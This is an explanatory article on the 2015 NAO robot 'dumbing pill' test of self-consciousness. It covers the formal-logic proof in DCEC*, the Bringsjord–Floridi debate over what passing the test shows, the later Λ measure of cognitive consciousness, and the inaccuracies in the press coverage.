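Bringsjord told Motherboard, Vice's technology site, that the NAOs were wonderful robots "but they fail". Even after checking the code from top to bottom, the group found that "things just simply go wrong" when they ran it, sometimes without any explanation. This is a common complaint about robots, whose motors, microphones and speakers can fail even when the program is correct. Without a count of the attempts, we can't tell whether the video shows a typical run or the best of many.

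The gap about voice recognition is more serious, because press reports filled it by crediting the robot with abilities that the group had not described. According to TechRadar's *Uh-oh, a robot just passed the self-awareness test*, the robot had to recognise its voice "as distinct from another robot's voice". The paper describes no such comparison, and the test did not require one, since no other robot was audible. R3 could have given the same answer if its program had treated any "I don't know" it heard as its own, or had merely noted that it had sent the sentence to a working speaker.

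The group could have helped to separate these possibilities with a control run, muting R3 as well and playing a recording of its voice saying "I don't know". A program that treated every such sentence as its own would then have wrongly concluded that R3 had not taken the dumbing pill. The two muted robots were already in much the same position, since they were sitting in a line with R3 when it spoke. If either had mistaken R3's words for its own, it would also have reached the wrong conclusion, but it could not have said so aloud.

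## How did the robot prove which pill it had received?

R3's second attempt succeeded because the prover could combine the fact that R3 had spoken with the fact that a robot does not speak after taking a dumbing pill. The proof takes six lines in DCEC*. One line depends on the premise that R3 knows it is R3, which Bringsjord and colleagues do not print.

### A logic for what agents know

DCEC* extends the event calculus, an older logic for describing what happens at what time and what changes as a result. This formula means that R3 takes a dumbing pill at time t2:

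`happens(action(R3, ingestDumbPill), t2)`

The event calculus has no safe way to express that somebody knows something. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, show what goes wrong if we treat "knows" as an ordinary relation. Suppose a detective knows that the killer is whoever owns the knife. Moe owns the knife, but the detective doesn't know that. Ordinary logic lets us swap two names for the same person, so we can replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe". This implies that the detective knows Moe is the killer, which contradicts what we assumed.

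DCEC* avoids the contradiction by giving knowledge an operator of its own and forbidding the swap inside it. The pill proof needs only a few pieces of notation:

| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `K(R3, t4, p)` | R3 knows at t4 that p is true |
| `C(t4, p)` | at t4 it is common knowledge that p is true |
| `S(R3, t4, p)` | R3 says p at t4 |
| `p → q` | if p, then q |
| `¬p` | p is false |
| `∀R` | for every R |

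There are similar operators for belief, perception, desire, intention and obligation.

Logicians usually explain operators like K with possible worlds. On that account, a prisoner knows that his fez is red if it is red in every arrangement that he can't rule out. DCEC* instead fixes the meaning of K by rules about what one may prove with it. Bello, Licato and Bringsjord (2015), in *Constraints on Freely Chosen Action for Moral Robots*, print a table of these rules, which include the following:

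- If an agent perceives something, it knows it.
- If an agent knows something, it also believes it.
- If an agent knows something, it is true.
- If something is common knowledge, every agent knows it.

Bello and colleagues reject possible worlds because using them produces odd models of knowledge and belief. In one well-known example, agents know every logical consequence of what they know, including theorems nobody has proved yet. But the 2017 version of the calculus has a rule with much the same effect. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord accept that people don't reason like this, and say the rule describes idealised agents.

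### What the robots knew at the start

Bringsjord and colleagues give the robots five formulas before the game begins. The names in italics are only for convenience.

It is common knowledge that a robot says nothing after it takes a dumbing pill. The symbol ψ stands for anything the robot might say.

`∀R, t, ti, tj ≥ ti, tk ≥ ti, ψ: C(t, happens(action(R, ingestDumbPill), ti) → ¬happens(action(R, S(R, tj, ψ)), tk))`

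R3 knows that it takes either a dumbing pill or a placebo at t2, but not both. The symbol ⊕ stands for this exclusive "or".

`K(R3, t2, ingestDumbPill ⊕ ingestPlacebo)`

*Order.* R3 always knows that the five moments come in order.

`∀t: K(R3, t, t1 < t2, ..., t4 < t5)`

*Forward rule.* If a robot knows that p implies q, and knows p, then it knows q.

`∀R, t, p, q: K(R, t, p → q) ∧ K(R, t, p) → K(R, t, q)`

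*Backward rule.* If a robot knows that p implies that q is false, and knows that q is true, then it knows that p is false.

`∀R, t, p, q: K(R, t, p → ¬q) ∧ K(R, t, q) → K(R, t, ¬p)`

The paper's versions of these formulas contain a few slips. The silence formula leaves out the time at which the robot fails to speak. It also introduces a time tk but never uses it. This is almost certainly the missing time, so the version above puts it back. The two-kinds formula joins the names of two actions without specifying who performs them or when.

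The paper also uses S in a way that the calculus doesn't strictly allow. In the grammar that Bello and colleagues print, `action` combines an agent with a type of action, such as swallowing a pill. But `S(R, t, ψ)` is a whole statement, "R says ψ at t", so it can't serve as the type of action. The group could have fixed this by defining "saying ψ" as a type of action, without changing the reasoning.

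The proof doesn't use the two-kinds formula or the forward rule. R3 would need the two-kinds formula to infer "I took a placebo" from "I did not take a dumbing pill", but the query is only about the dumbing pill.

Bringsjord and colleagues admit that they chose the form of the backward rule to make this example easier. The textbook version, modus tollens, says that if p implies q and q is false, then p is false. To use it, the prover would first have had to turn "R3 spoke" into "it is false that R3 did not speak". The group's version skips this step, but it doesn't let R3 prove anything that ordinary logic would not.

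### Why the first attempt fails

The query that the prover has to derive is the same in both runs:

`K(R3, t4, ¬happens(action(R3, ingestDumbPill), t2))`

The prover can't prove the query yet. Suppose R3 did take a dumbing pill and has been silent ever since. All five starting formulas would still be true, but the query would be false, because nobody can know something that isn't true. A valid proof never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, so the query can't be proved from these five formulas, however long the prover searches.

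R3's "I don't know" means only that the search failed. McCarthy had to prove that his first two wise men did not know the answer, but the program does not prove this about R3, because no later step depends on R3's ignorance.

Treating a failed search as ignorance would be riskier in a larger problem. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord point out that even first-order logic is undecidable, so no program can always determine whether a statement follows from given premises. A robot with much more to consider would have to stop searching at some point and might then say "I don't know" about something it could have proved.

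### The proof

After R3 speaks, its store gains one more formula, which the program supplied directly in the simulation:

`K(I, t4, happens(action(I*, S(I*, t4, "I don't know")), t4))`

This means "I know at t4 that I myself said 'I don't know' at t4." `I*` denotes an agent thinking of itself as itself.

To keep the proof readable, let D stand for "R3 takes a dumbing pill at t2" and U for "R3 says 'I don't know' at t4". The query is then `K(R3, t4, ¬D)`. Bringsjord and colleagues leave the proof for the reader to check, and it can go as follows:

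| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `t2 < t4` | R3 knows that t2 comes before t3 and t3 before t4, and whatever it knows is true |
| 2 | `C(t4, D → ¬U)` | the silence formula, applied to R3, with the pill at t2 and the speech at t4 |
| 3 | `K(R3, t4, D → ¬U)` | every agent knows what is common knowledge |
| 4 | `K(I, t4, happens(action(I*, S(I*, t4, "I don't know")), t4))` | the added formula |
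| 5 | `K(R3, t4, U)` | line 4, if R3 knows that it is the "I" who spoke |
| 6 | `K(R3, t4, ¬D)` | the backward rule, applied to lines 3 and 5 |

One new premise is enough because the silence formula had already linked the pill to speech, so R3 lacked only a fact about whether it had spoken. The new premise supplies that fact. It rules out the possibility that R3 took a dumbing pill and stayed silent, which had blocked the first attempt.

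Floridi's own argument is about ability. In a passage reproduced in the University at Buffalo's *Floridi (2005) quotes* (2009), A reasons that with the dumbing tablet he "would not have been able to report" his ignorance. The silence formula covers only what a robot does, not what it could do. This makes no difference to R3, since a robot that has spoken was able to speak. RAIR Lab's *The Deontic Cognitive Event Calculus (DCEC*)* lists operators for possibility and necessity among the tools still in development.

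Line 6 of the proof means that R3 knew at t4 that it had not taken a dumbing pill, but t4 is also when R3 said it didn't know. Read literally, then, R3's first answer was already false when R3 gave it. This happens because the group uses one moment for both speaking and registering the speech. Asking what R3 knows at t5 would avoid the problem, provided that R3 still remembered at t5 what it had said.

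### From "I" to R3

Line 4 is about "I" and line 5 is about R3, but none of the printed formulas connects the two. The "I" can hardly be anyone but R3, because the added formula is in R3's own store. The missing connection still matters because the group designed DCEC* to keep first-person beliefs separate from beliefs about a named individual, and the asterisk marks the version that can do so.

The difference is the same as in the old photograph example. Bello and colleagues show how it affects behaviour with a story by the philosopher John Perry, in which Perry follows a trail of sugar around a supermarket. He has no reason to look in his own trolley until he realises that he is the shopper with the torn bag.

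Bringsjord and colleagues say their logic respects this difference, and they present this as a strength. According to a theorem they report for DCEC*, when an agent has a first-person belief that it has some property, no formula attributing that property to a named individual can be proved. Line 5 attributes having said "I don't know" to a named individual, R3. If the theorem means that the first-person belief is not enough for such a proof, line 5 does not follow from line 4 without another premise.

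Adding the plain fact that "I" am R3 would not be enough either. The detective could not conclude that Moe was the killer from the mere fact that Moe owned the knife, because he also had to know it. In the same way, R3 has to know that it is R3:

`K(R3, t4, I* = R3)`

With this premise, R3 can replace `I*` with its own name inside what it knows, and line 5 follows. Bringsjord and colleagues report that they checked the proof with their laboratory's prover, so their code presumably equated the two somewhere, which a programmer could do in a single line.

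The group could also have avoided the problem by asking the question in the first person:

`K(I, t4, ¬happens(action(I*, ingestDumbPill), t2))`

The silence formula applies to every agent, including `I*`, so the robot could prove "I did not take a dumbing pill" without knowing that its name was R3. The program that translates the tester's English would only have to turn "you" into `I*` instead of R3.

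### Why silence proves nothing

The two muted robots can't prove that they took the dumbing pill. The silence formula lets a robot infer silence from the pill, but not the reverse, since a robot may also be silent because it never tried to speak or its loudspeaker is broken.

To prove that it had taken a dumbing pill, a muted robot, R1, would have to know three more things:

1. If a robot has not taken a dumbing pill and tries to speak, it succeeds.
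2. R1 tried to speak at t4.
3. R1 did not speak at t4.

R1 could then reason that its attempt would have succeeded with a placebo, so it must have received a dumbing pill. None of the three is among the printed premises.

Bello and colleagues use an assumption similar to the first of these in a simulation of a robot that a virus has hijacked. They assume that an agent carries out any action it intends, unless it is busy with another one. They also assume that every agent perceives everything that happens. Even with both assumptions, R1 would have trouble establishing that it had not spoken, because the rules of the calculus let an agent go from perceiving something to knowing it, but not from failing to perceive its own voice to knowing that it was silent.

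Assuming that every robot with a placebo can speak could also lead to a false conclusion. If R3's loudspeaker had failed, R3 would have wrongly concluded that it had taken a dumbing pill. R3's actual proof avoids this risk, although it depends on R3 correctly registering that it spoke.

R1 could not have learned its state from R3's voice either. If R1 recognised R3's voice, it could prove that R3 had not taken a dumbing pill. In Floridi's game, R1 might still have taken one of the two remaining harmless tablets or one of the two dumbing ones. If R1 had known that exactly two of the three robots were mute, it could have worked out that it was one of them, much as the prisoners work out their colours in the fez game. But the printed premises don't include how many pills of each kind there are or how many robots are mute.

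### Later versions and provers

The proof updates one from Bringsjord's *Meeting Floridi's challenge to artificial intelligence from the knowledge-game test for self-consciousness*. Bringsjord and colleagues concede that sophisticated agents don't build every proof from scratch in this way. They think robots will eventually need proof methods, which are ready-made procedures for finding common kinds of proof from very little input. Arkoudas and Bringsjord had already written some for the false-belief test, in which a child must realise that someone else believes something untrue.

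According to *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (2021), a 2009 predecessor of the calculus had no operators for obligation and relied on a proof system called Athena. Bringsjord and colleagues used an early version of a prover made for DCEC* itself. The RAIR Lab's page on the calculus offers two such provers, TALOS and ShadowProver, both built on existing programs for first-order logic.

Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, describe how ShadowProver works. First-order provers are fast after decades of development, but they aren't built to handle K. Treating K as an ordinary relation brings back the detective's contradiction. Writing all the rules for K into first-order logic gives correct results, but the search can be very slow. ShadowProver replaces each statement about knowledge with a meaningless label, a step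 called shadowing, and then runs the first-order prover. If that fails, it applies the rules for knowledge and belief to produce new statements and tries again.

In the pill proof, ShadowProver would replace lines 3 and 5 with labels such as X and Y, and the query with Z. The first-order prover can't derive Z from X and Y, because the labels hide the content of the statements. ShadowProver would then take two statements that R3 knows, "if D, then not U" and "U", and derive "not D" from them by ordinary logic. It would add the statement that R3 knows "not D". That statement has the label Z, so the first-order prover's next attempt succeeds.

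Two papers give times for harder problems. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord applied ShadowProver to two versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save two people from a runaway trolley either by diverting it towards a third person or by pushing that person in front of it. The program had to check whether each action satisfied the doctrine of double effect, which allows harm as a side effect but not as a means. In *Learning Ex Nihilo* (2019), Bringsjord and Govindarajulu used a later system based on the same technique to simulate a dinner guest drawing conclusions about his drink and his host.

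| Problem | Source | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Checking, for both trolley cases, that the action is not forbidden and that the agent intends only the good effects | Govindarajulu and Bringsjord | 0.57 seconds |
| Checking that diverting the trolley does not use the harm as a means | Govindarajulu and Bringsjord | 0.49 seconds |
| Finding that pushing the person does use the harm as a means | Govindarajulu and Bringsjord | 0.055 seconds |
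| Proving that the guest's drink is an aperitif | Bringsjord and Govindarajulu | about 0.1 milliseconds |
| Proving what the guest and host believe about each other's beliefs | Bringsjord and Govindarajulu | about 0.9 seconds |

The dinner-party paper gives two times, both for the same figure, but the longer one is presumably for the nested beliefs. Neither paper gives a time for the pill proof, which involves only one agent's knowledge and no nesting.

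The laboratory has also corrected a misprint in the 2015 table's rule for drawing conclusions from what an agent knows. An agent that knows φ1, and knows that φ1 implies φ2, should come to know φ2. The table instead has φ3, which could be any statement, so an agent could end up "knowing" anything, including which pill it had taken. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord print the correct version, but the lecture slides *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* (Bringsjord and Giancola, 2019) include both versions. The 2015 table also labels its rule for common knowledge R3, which is unrelated to the robot.

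The group has since used the calculus for more than puzzles. Peveler, Govindarajulu and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Cognitive and Immersive Systems*, applied it to a meeting room that tracks what each participant believes, so it can help someone who has missed part of the discussion. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* describes a simulation in which ShadowProver proves that a person's intended action is ethically impermissible, and the AI then blocks it.

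First-person beliefs have been harder to automate. Govindarajulu and colleagues list them among the four things a logic for ethics must be able to express, because some moral rules treat harm to oneself differently from harm to others. But the simplified calculus they use to explain their algorithm meets only the other three requirements. They also leave for future work a proof that the algorithm is sound and complete, meaning it proves only what follows from the premises and can prove everything that does.

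## What did Bringsjord and Floridi say a pass would show?

R3 proved a fact about a pill. Whether a robot that does this has passed a test of self-consciousness is a separate question, which Bringsjord and Floridi had discussed five years earlier in the journal *Metaphilosophy*. They agreed on a good deal, including that the best machines engineers could build with the computer science of the time would be zombies. Floridi expected such machines to outdo humans at most of the behaviour they imitated, though not at understanding meaning.

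### The exchange in 2010

In *Meeting Floridi's challenge to artificial intelligence from the knowledge-game test for self-consciousness*, Bringsjord wrote the dumbing-pill game out in formal logic and proved that a future robot in R3's position could, in theory, reach the right answer. He wrote that the game "purportedly ensures that those who pass it are self-conscious". Because he included "purportedly", he was still free to say that a robot could win without being self-conscious.

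Bringsjord also wrote that logic-based AI could handle some self-answering questions, but he conceded that even foreseeable AI was "impotent in the face of any arbitrary natural-language question". Floridi quotes this concession in his reply. In other words, engineers could prepare a robot for the question about the pill, but the robot couldn't answer if the guard asked something else.

Floridi granted that Bringsjord might be right about foreseeable machines, but cautioned that the proof left out many details and that a design that works on paper can fail when somebody builds it. He added that people might disagree about what counts as passing. He thought a candidate had to pass regularly and consistently, in the opinion of qualified judges, and not "only thanks to a favourable setting". In his comparison with a reading test, someone who can read only now and then, and only from a text he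 has already memorised, cannot read.

Floridi took Bringsjord's concession about ordinary language as support for his caution. Since the arrival of language models, the concession no longer supports it, but Floridi's standard for passing doesn't depend on the concession. A machine that can take any question is better placed to meet that standard.

### A test or a challenge?

Floridi's main complaint was that Bringsjord had answered a challenge he had never issued. He explained the difference with a man called John and a marathon:

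- "John cannot run the marathon" is a challenge. If John runs it, the statement is false.
- "If John runs the marathon, then he is fit" is a test. If John runs it, we conclude that he is fit.

In the pill game, the challenge would be the claim that no machine can win, and the test is the claim that any agent that wins is self-conscious. A machine's winning run meets the challenge and passes the test, but it refutes only the first claim. Floridi said he was interested only in the test. He pointed to a 2005 passage in which he had declined to say that machines would never win, and had described the game as a way to check whether anyone had achieved artificial intelligence or artificial consciousness.

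Bringsjord had some reason to read Floridi differently, because Floridi had also predicted that "current and foreseeable" machines would lose. That prediction is a challenge with a time limit, and Floridi repeated it in his reply.

Given this distinction, a machine's win in the dumbing-pill game would not by itself refute Floridi's test, but a zombie's win would. Similarly, if John finished the marathon and his doctor then found that he was badly unfit, the test would be wrong, because running a marathon did not guarantee fitness. Yet Floridi agreed with Bringsjord that the best machines would be zombies, and said he would not be surprised if Bringsjord were completely right that machines could pass. If both claims are true, winning the game does not show that the winner is self-conscious.

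In 2010, Floridi also described the game's purpose more narrowly, as letting you show how you know you are conscious, given that you are. Your answer still works only if zombies lose, even though this purpose seems to concern only conscious players.

### The disclaimer of 2015

In a section of the robot paper headed "Disclaimer: Tests and Structure Only", Bringsjord and colleagues state that Bringsjord doesn't believe any of their robots, simulated or physical, is self-conscious. He reasons that true self-consciousness would require phenomenal consciousness, which a mere machine cannot have. He concludes that all robots are zombies, "but these zombies can be engineered to pass tests".

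Bringsjord does not argue in the disclaimer that conscious machines are impossible. For that argument, he refers readers to his earlier work, including a 1992 book, *What Robots Can and Can't Be*, and a 2007 article, in whose title he says that an honest person offered a billion dollars for a conscious robot must decline. An honest engineer might also decline for the weaker reason that nobody yet knows how to build one. In *Introducing Λ for Measuring Cognitive Consciousness* (2019), Bringsjord and Govindarajulu cite the same article for a claim closer to this weaker one, that any such attempt is a non-starter "at least at present".

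Bringsjord says that some of his co-authors may well reject his view, but that this doesn't matter because they are doing engineering, not metaphysics.

He does claim that engineers can specify the "logico-mathematical structure" of self-consciousness and have a computer process it. Suppose someone with a headache thinks, "I am in pain, and I don't want to be in pain an hour from now, so I'll take a tablet." The structure of his thought includes a belief about his own state, a desire about his own future and an intention to act. A program can store formulas with that structure and draw the same conclusion from them, whether or not it feels pain. R3's formula about having said "I don't know" has the structure of a first-person thought in this sense.

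### Psychometric AI

Bringsjord calls his general approach Psychometric AI. He replaces a philosophical question about machine minds with the task of building a machine that passes a well-defined test. In this case, he asks whether robots can pass this test for self-consciousness instead of whether they can be self-conscious. Bringsjord and colleagues say this follows the spirit of Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 that we ask whether machines can pass for human in a written conversation instead of whether they can think.

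The new question is more practical because engineers know what to build, and people who disagree about consciousness can still agree on whether the robot gave the right answer. But it differs in substance from the old question, since Bringsjord answers yes to the new one and no to the old one. He had settled on "no" long before the robots took the test, so their performance could not have changed his mind.

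The group had already applied this approach to the mirror test, in which researchers mark an animal's head where it can see the mark only in a mirror, and watch whether it touches its own head. They simulated a robot called Cogito that reasons as follows:

1. Cogito waves left and then right, and sees another agent make the same movements at the same time.
2. It has a rule that any agent who copies it twice in this way is its reflection, so it concludes that it is looking at itself.
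3. It sees a red splotch on the other agent's head. A rule about mirrors lets it conclude that it has one too.
4. It doesn't want a splotch and knows that wiping its forehead would remove it, so it forms the intention to wipe.

An animal's pass is interesting because the animal has worked out that the figure in the mirror is itself. Cogito's programmers gave it a rule for recognizing its reflection. The rule is unreliable, because Cogito would mistake a second robot that copied two of its waves for its own reflection. Under another of the printed formulas, Cogito believes at every moment that it has no splotch, which contradicts what it concludes from the mirror. The group presumably meant this formula to describe only what Cogito believed before it looked.

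Bringsjord and colleagues write that Cogito can "provably" pass the mirror test, meaning that the right behaviour follows from the formulas in its program. How much we can learn from this about self-recognition depends on what the formulas contain, and Cogito's include the recognition itself.

### Why the group wanted morally competent robots

The group had a practical reason for wanting robots that pass such tests. The US Office of Naval Research funded the work as part of research on moral reasoning, and Bringsjord and colleagues open the paper by suggesting that moral competence in a social world requires self-consciousness. They write that a mouse cannot tell itself that it ought to share its cheese even if its brother refuses to.

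In their other example, a man called Black threatens to shoot you unless you steal a chocolate bar from a shop for him. You take the bar, but Black is to blame for the theft. The group argues that this verdict presupposes self-consciousness in some form. A robot working among people would also need to discuss such cases, so it would have to be able to make and reason about statements like "I am not to blame."

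For this, the robot needs to distinguish its own actions and obligations from other people's, but it doesn't need to feel anything. Formulas with the right structure might be enough, so Bringsjord's modest claim about structure suits the moral project well.

The group goes further, stating that an agent must pass a test of this kind before anyone can regard it as morally competent. They give no argument for this requirement. The pill game involves no obligations, blame or choices that affect anyone else, and a robot could win it while being hopeless at moral decisions. Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge that they had not yet fully worked out the role of first-person formulas in moral reasoning, and list this among their next steps.

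### Can the title and the disclaimer both be true?

*Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness* says in its introduction that it will show behaviour suggesting that self-consciousness "is present". A page later, Bringsjord denies that it is. The conflict goes beyond wording, because it involves four claims that cannot all be true.

| Claim | Floridi | Bringsjord |
|---|---|---|
| R3 passed the test | has grounds to deny it, given what he wrote in 2010 | accepts it |
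| Any agent that passes is self-conscious | accepts it | has to reject it |
| Any self-conscious agent has phenomenal consciousness | accepts it | accepts it |
| No machine has phenomenal consciousness | doubts that anyone will build one that does, but doesn't rule it out | accepts it |

The first three claims together imply that R3 had phenomenal consciousness, which contradicts the fourth. Both men accept that self-consciousness requires phenomenal consciousness, although this was the shakiest premise in Floridi's reply to Dretske. Someone who rejected that premise could say R3 was self-conscious but felt nothing. Bringsjord can't, so if he thinks R3 passed, he has to deny that passing shows self-consciousness.

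Floridi presented the game as a way to tell conscious agents from zombies and robots. Bringsjord does not openly deny this, but the abstract credits Floridi with having explained why a robot that passes has met "some of the structural requirements for self-consciousness". That is a weaker claim, because a test that detects only structure cannot tell conscious agents from zombies if zombies can have the structure too.

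Bringsjord could defend his title by stressing the word "human". A breathalyser shows that a driver has been drinking because drinking is normally what puts alcohol on a driver's breath, but a balloon filled with alcohol vapour would give the same reading. Similarly, a human who wins the pill game may do so by being self-conscious, while a robot gets the same result by processing formulas. The robots would then have passed a human test of self-consciousness, as the title says, without being self-conscious.

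This defence is consistent, but it means accepting that Floridi's test doesn't work on machines, so Bringsjord can no longer use Floridi's argument to explain why the pill game has anything to do with self-consciousness. He would need his own argument that winning requires even the structure of self-consciousness, rather than just a short deduction about who spoke.

Floridi could instead deny that R3 passed. The group describes one successful run of each version, with a question it had chosen in advance and premises it had selected to fit. This resembles Floridi's example of the reader who has memorised the text. If R3 did not pass, its performance does not refute his test, and the paper's title is false.

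For this reply to work, Floridi would have to say beforehand what a fair setting is. He might require many runs, new questions and judges who had not built the robot. But if he rejected every winning machine on the grounds that machines aren't conscious, no result could count against the test, and nobody could use it to check for artificial consciousness, which he said was one of its purposes.

The two men would disagree more sharply about a robot that won every time, whatever the question, in front of judges Floridi trusted. Floridi would have to accept that it was self-conscious or give up his test, but Bringsjord would still call it a zombie.

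### From self-consciousness to "cognitive consciousness"

After 2015, the group adopted the term *cognitive consciousness*, which would have made the paper's title less misleading. Peveler and colleagues define it as the logical and mathematical structure of thinking at or above the human level, as it unfolds over time. It has nothing to do with feelings. They say researchers have "significantly mechanized and implemented" cognitive self-consciousness, and cite Bringsjord's 2010 article and the 2015 paper as evidence. On this account, R3 had some cognitive self-consciousness but no phenomenal consciousness.

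The idea grew into a research programme. The publication list of RAIR Lab (2022) includes a set of axioms for consciousness from 2018 and papers on how to measure it from 2019 and 2020. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu invented the measure, called Λ (lambda), in the summer of 2017, after Bringsjord argued with the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch at a workshop. Tononi's integrated information theory holds that a system is conscious to the extent that it integrates information, and assigns each system a number called Φ (phi).

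Λ measures how complex an agent's mental states are, without regard to feeling. It gives separate numbers for different types of state, such as belief, knowledge and intention, and for several kinds of complexity. One kind is how deeply the states nest, as in "I believe that you believe that I believe". Another is the number of alternating blocks of "for every" and "there is" in a state's content. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu give the calculus definition of a limit as an example, which has three blocks in the form "for every ε there is a δ such that for every x...". An agent who knows that somebody else knows this definition, and has no other thoughts, scores `Λ[K, 1] = 3`, where the 1 stands for this way of counting.

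They do not work out a score for R3, but it would probably be low. R3's final conclusion, that it did not take the dumbing pill, contains no "for every" and isn't about what anyone else knows. The prisoner who solves the fez puzzle should score higher for nesting, although the group had called the pill game harder. The draft also lists no separate score within Λ for thinking about oneself as oneself, which is what Floridi's fourth game was meant to test.

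According to Bringsjord and Govindarajulu, insects and AI systems that rely purely on machine learning have a Λ of zero, because they have no beliefs or other mental states for Λ to measure. Edgar Allan Poe's fictional detective Dupin scores highly, because he reasons about what a criminal believes about the beliefs of the detectives pursuing him.

In the same year, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argued in *Towards a Computable & Harnessable Model of Consciousness* that a good model of consciousness should be "harnessable", meaning that the systems it rates as more conscious should generally be more useful. Λ now does badly by this standard, because the most capable AI systems today are neural networks, which score zero unless we can attribute beliefs to them.

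Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also list four things that a model should require of any system it counts as conscious:

- It can tell apart "the second tallest person sees a flower", "that person on the right sees a flower" and "I myself see a flower", even when all three are about itself.
- It can believe that it sees a flower, that it sees itself seeing a flower, and so on without limit, and nobody has artificially built these beliefs in.
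- It keeps acting in non-trivial ways over a long period.
- It can form beliefs about other agents.

R3's formula about its own speech has the same first-person form as the flower example, but the demonstration did not test any of the other abilities. The ban on built-in beliefs would also be a problem for the simulated R3, because its program gave it the belief that it had spoken. To meet the first two requirements, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord propose a model of computation in which a machine's state can contain itself. They leave open whether this model meets the requirement of acting over a long period.

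Bringsjord still denies that robots have feelings. In Mind Matters' *Consciousness Conundrum* (2024), a podcast interview, he compares two household robots. One has separate modules for cooking and laundry, while the other shares information between its tasks. Integrated information theory implies that the second is more conscious, which he calls nonsense because neither is conscious. He recalls that John McCarthy also thought a machine could have the structure that produces intelligent behaviour without feelings.

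Bringsjord also raises a moral objection to researchers who look for phenomenal consciousness in quantum computers. He asks how it could be acceptable to build such a machine if they believe it might feel something. He and Govindarajulu also planned to extend Λ to quantum computing, but his own view raises no such objection to that work. Mind Matters' *Why Logic and Cognition Set Us Apart from Machines* (2026), an older interview re-released in March 2026, covers the same dispute, and in it Bringsjord again proposes cognitive consciousness as the better alternative to Tononi's theory.

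## How did the press report the result, and how accurately?

Most people who heard about the robots in 2015 read about them on news sites, several weeks before the paper came out. Many reporters wrote that a robot had shown self-awareness, and few mentioned Bringsjord's view that no robot can be self-conscious. The exaggeration came partly from the reporters and partly from the group.

### Two weeks of coverage

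The NAO robots passed the test on 9 July. The Robot Report's *Robot passes self awareness test* reports that they performed it in front of the press at Rensselaer, and the lab put a video on YouTube. The story was on Twitter by 16 July. Business Insider's *This robot passed a 'self-awareness' test that only humans could handle* reproduces two posts. One from that day welcomed self-aware robots as an interesting step forward, and one from 18 July asked in capitals why anyone was making them.

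IFLScience's *Robot Demonstrates Self-Awareness* (2015) and reports in Engadget and The Christian Science Monitor appeared on 17 July. Vice must have published its interview with Bringsjord by then, because IFLScience quotes it. On 18 July Responsible Intelligent Systems called the coverage "a gross exaggeration", but The Independent and The Escapist (2015) still reported the story on 20 July. On 24 July the Center for the Future of Museums asked readers of *Futurist Friday* (2015), a blog post for museum staff, whether they could imagine giving robots legal rights.

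On 27 July the robotics site Robohub passed on a Business Insider headline about "the man who created the world's first self aware robot". CNNMoney's *July 2015* (2015) followed on 28 July under the heading "Human status, check!" Both appeared more than a month before the conference in Kobe, Japan, where the group was due to present the paper, opened on 31 August.

Many of these outlets rewrote one another's stories. SlashGear's *NAO Robot Becomes Self-Aware Very Briefly* credits Popular Science's *Self-Aware Robot Shows Progress of AI*, Gizmodo credits The Independent, The Escapist credits CNET, and The Robot Report credits Phys.org. The Independent borrowed a phrase from New Scientist when it conceded that the test was hardly "scaling the foothills of consciousness".

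When outlets copied one another, they sometimes attributed words to the wrong people. Vice's reporter described the puzzle as a test for "a mathematically verifiable awareness of the self", without attributing the words to anyone. A few days later Digital Trends put the same words in quotation marks and credited them to the researchers. Business Insider then wrote that researchers had told Digital Trends this.

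### Passing a test and becoming self-aware

The press most commonly claimed that a robot had passed a self-awareness test. TechRadar, The Independent and Digital Trends all said so in their headlines. The paper's title is similar but uses the term "self-consciousness".

Other outlets went further and wrote that the robot became self-aware during the test. Engadget called it self-aware "at that particular point in time", and The Robot Report wrote that the change happened when the robot heard its voice and raised its hand. CNNMoney was impressed that a robot could "become conscious of its own words and actions".

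Bringsjord and colleagues don't describe R3 as becoming self-conscious during the test. Between its two answers, R3 gained one fact and proved another from it. In Floridi's argument, too, a player wins because it is already self-conscious.

TechRadar noticed a problem with singling out one robot. It assumed that all three ran the same code and concluded that all three had "technically" passed. The two muted robots did not pass, because they never reached the answer. But if R3's program had made it self-aware, muted robots running the same program would have been self-aware too.

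Several outlets were more careful, though not always consistent. Gizmodo wrote that no true self-awareness was involved, and that passing a test of self-awareness doesn't show that a robot has it, just as passing the Turing test doesn't show human-like intelligence. A few lines earlier, though, it called R3's correction an example of self-awareness "in very basic form". The Escapist told readers that this was not sentience, and found the robots impressive only "if they're programmed as advertised". IFLScience called the test "obviously rather limited" but thought it suggested that programmers could create self-awareness.

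Gizmodo also warned that the robots' cuteness and human-like gestures tempt people to credit them with more intelligence than they deserve. Digital Trends, for example, called R3's correction "delightfully and adorably child-like", although the raised hand and the apology play no part in the proof. In the simulation, R3 had proved the same formula and announced it in a text message.

### Checking the details

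Four statements recur in the coverage, and the paper supports none of them as the outlets put it.

| Claim | Where it appeared | What Bringsjord and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|
| The robots solved the classic hat puzzle | TechRadar, The Independent | They took Floridi's pill test, which is a variant of that puzzle |
| The researchers told the robots that two of them had received dumbing pills | Engadget, The Christian Science Monitor, Popular Science | The group muted two robots "unknown to them", and the printed premises don't say how many were mute |
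| The winner told its own voice apart from another robot's | TechRadar, The Escapist | R3 heard itself speak, and no other robot was audible |
| This was a first | Center for the Future of Museums, Popular Science, The Escapist, CNNMoney | The group's earlier robot, Cogito, had already passed the mirror test |

Outlets that explained the hat puzzle often gave a solution that has little to do with what the wise men know. In TechRadar's and Business Insider's versions, each hat is blue or white and the king promises that the contest is fair. Both outlets reason that a fair contest requires three hats of the same colour. If so, a wise man could work out his own colour by looking at another man's hat, without considering the other men's silence or what they know.

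Business Insider reported that Bringsjord's group called the hat puzzle the "ultimate sifter" because only a person could pass it. Floridi had argued that zombies and robots could win it as easily as humans. Vice did distinguish Floridi's test from the hat puzzle, but wrote that he designed it because the hat puzzle wasn't difficult enough for computers. Floridi actually wanted a test that only conscious agents could pass.

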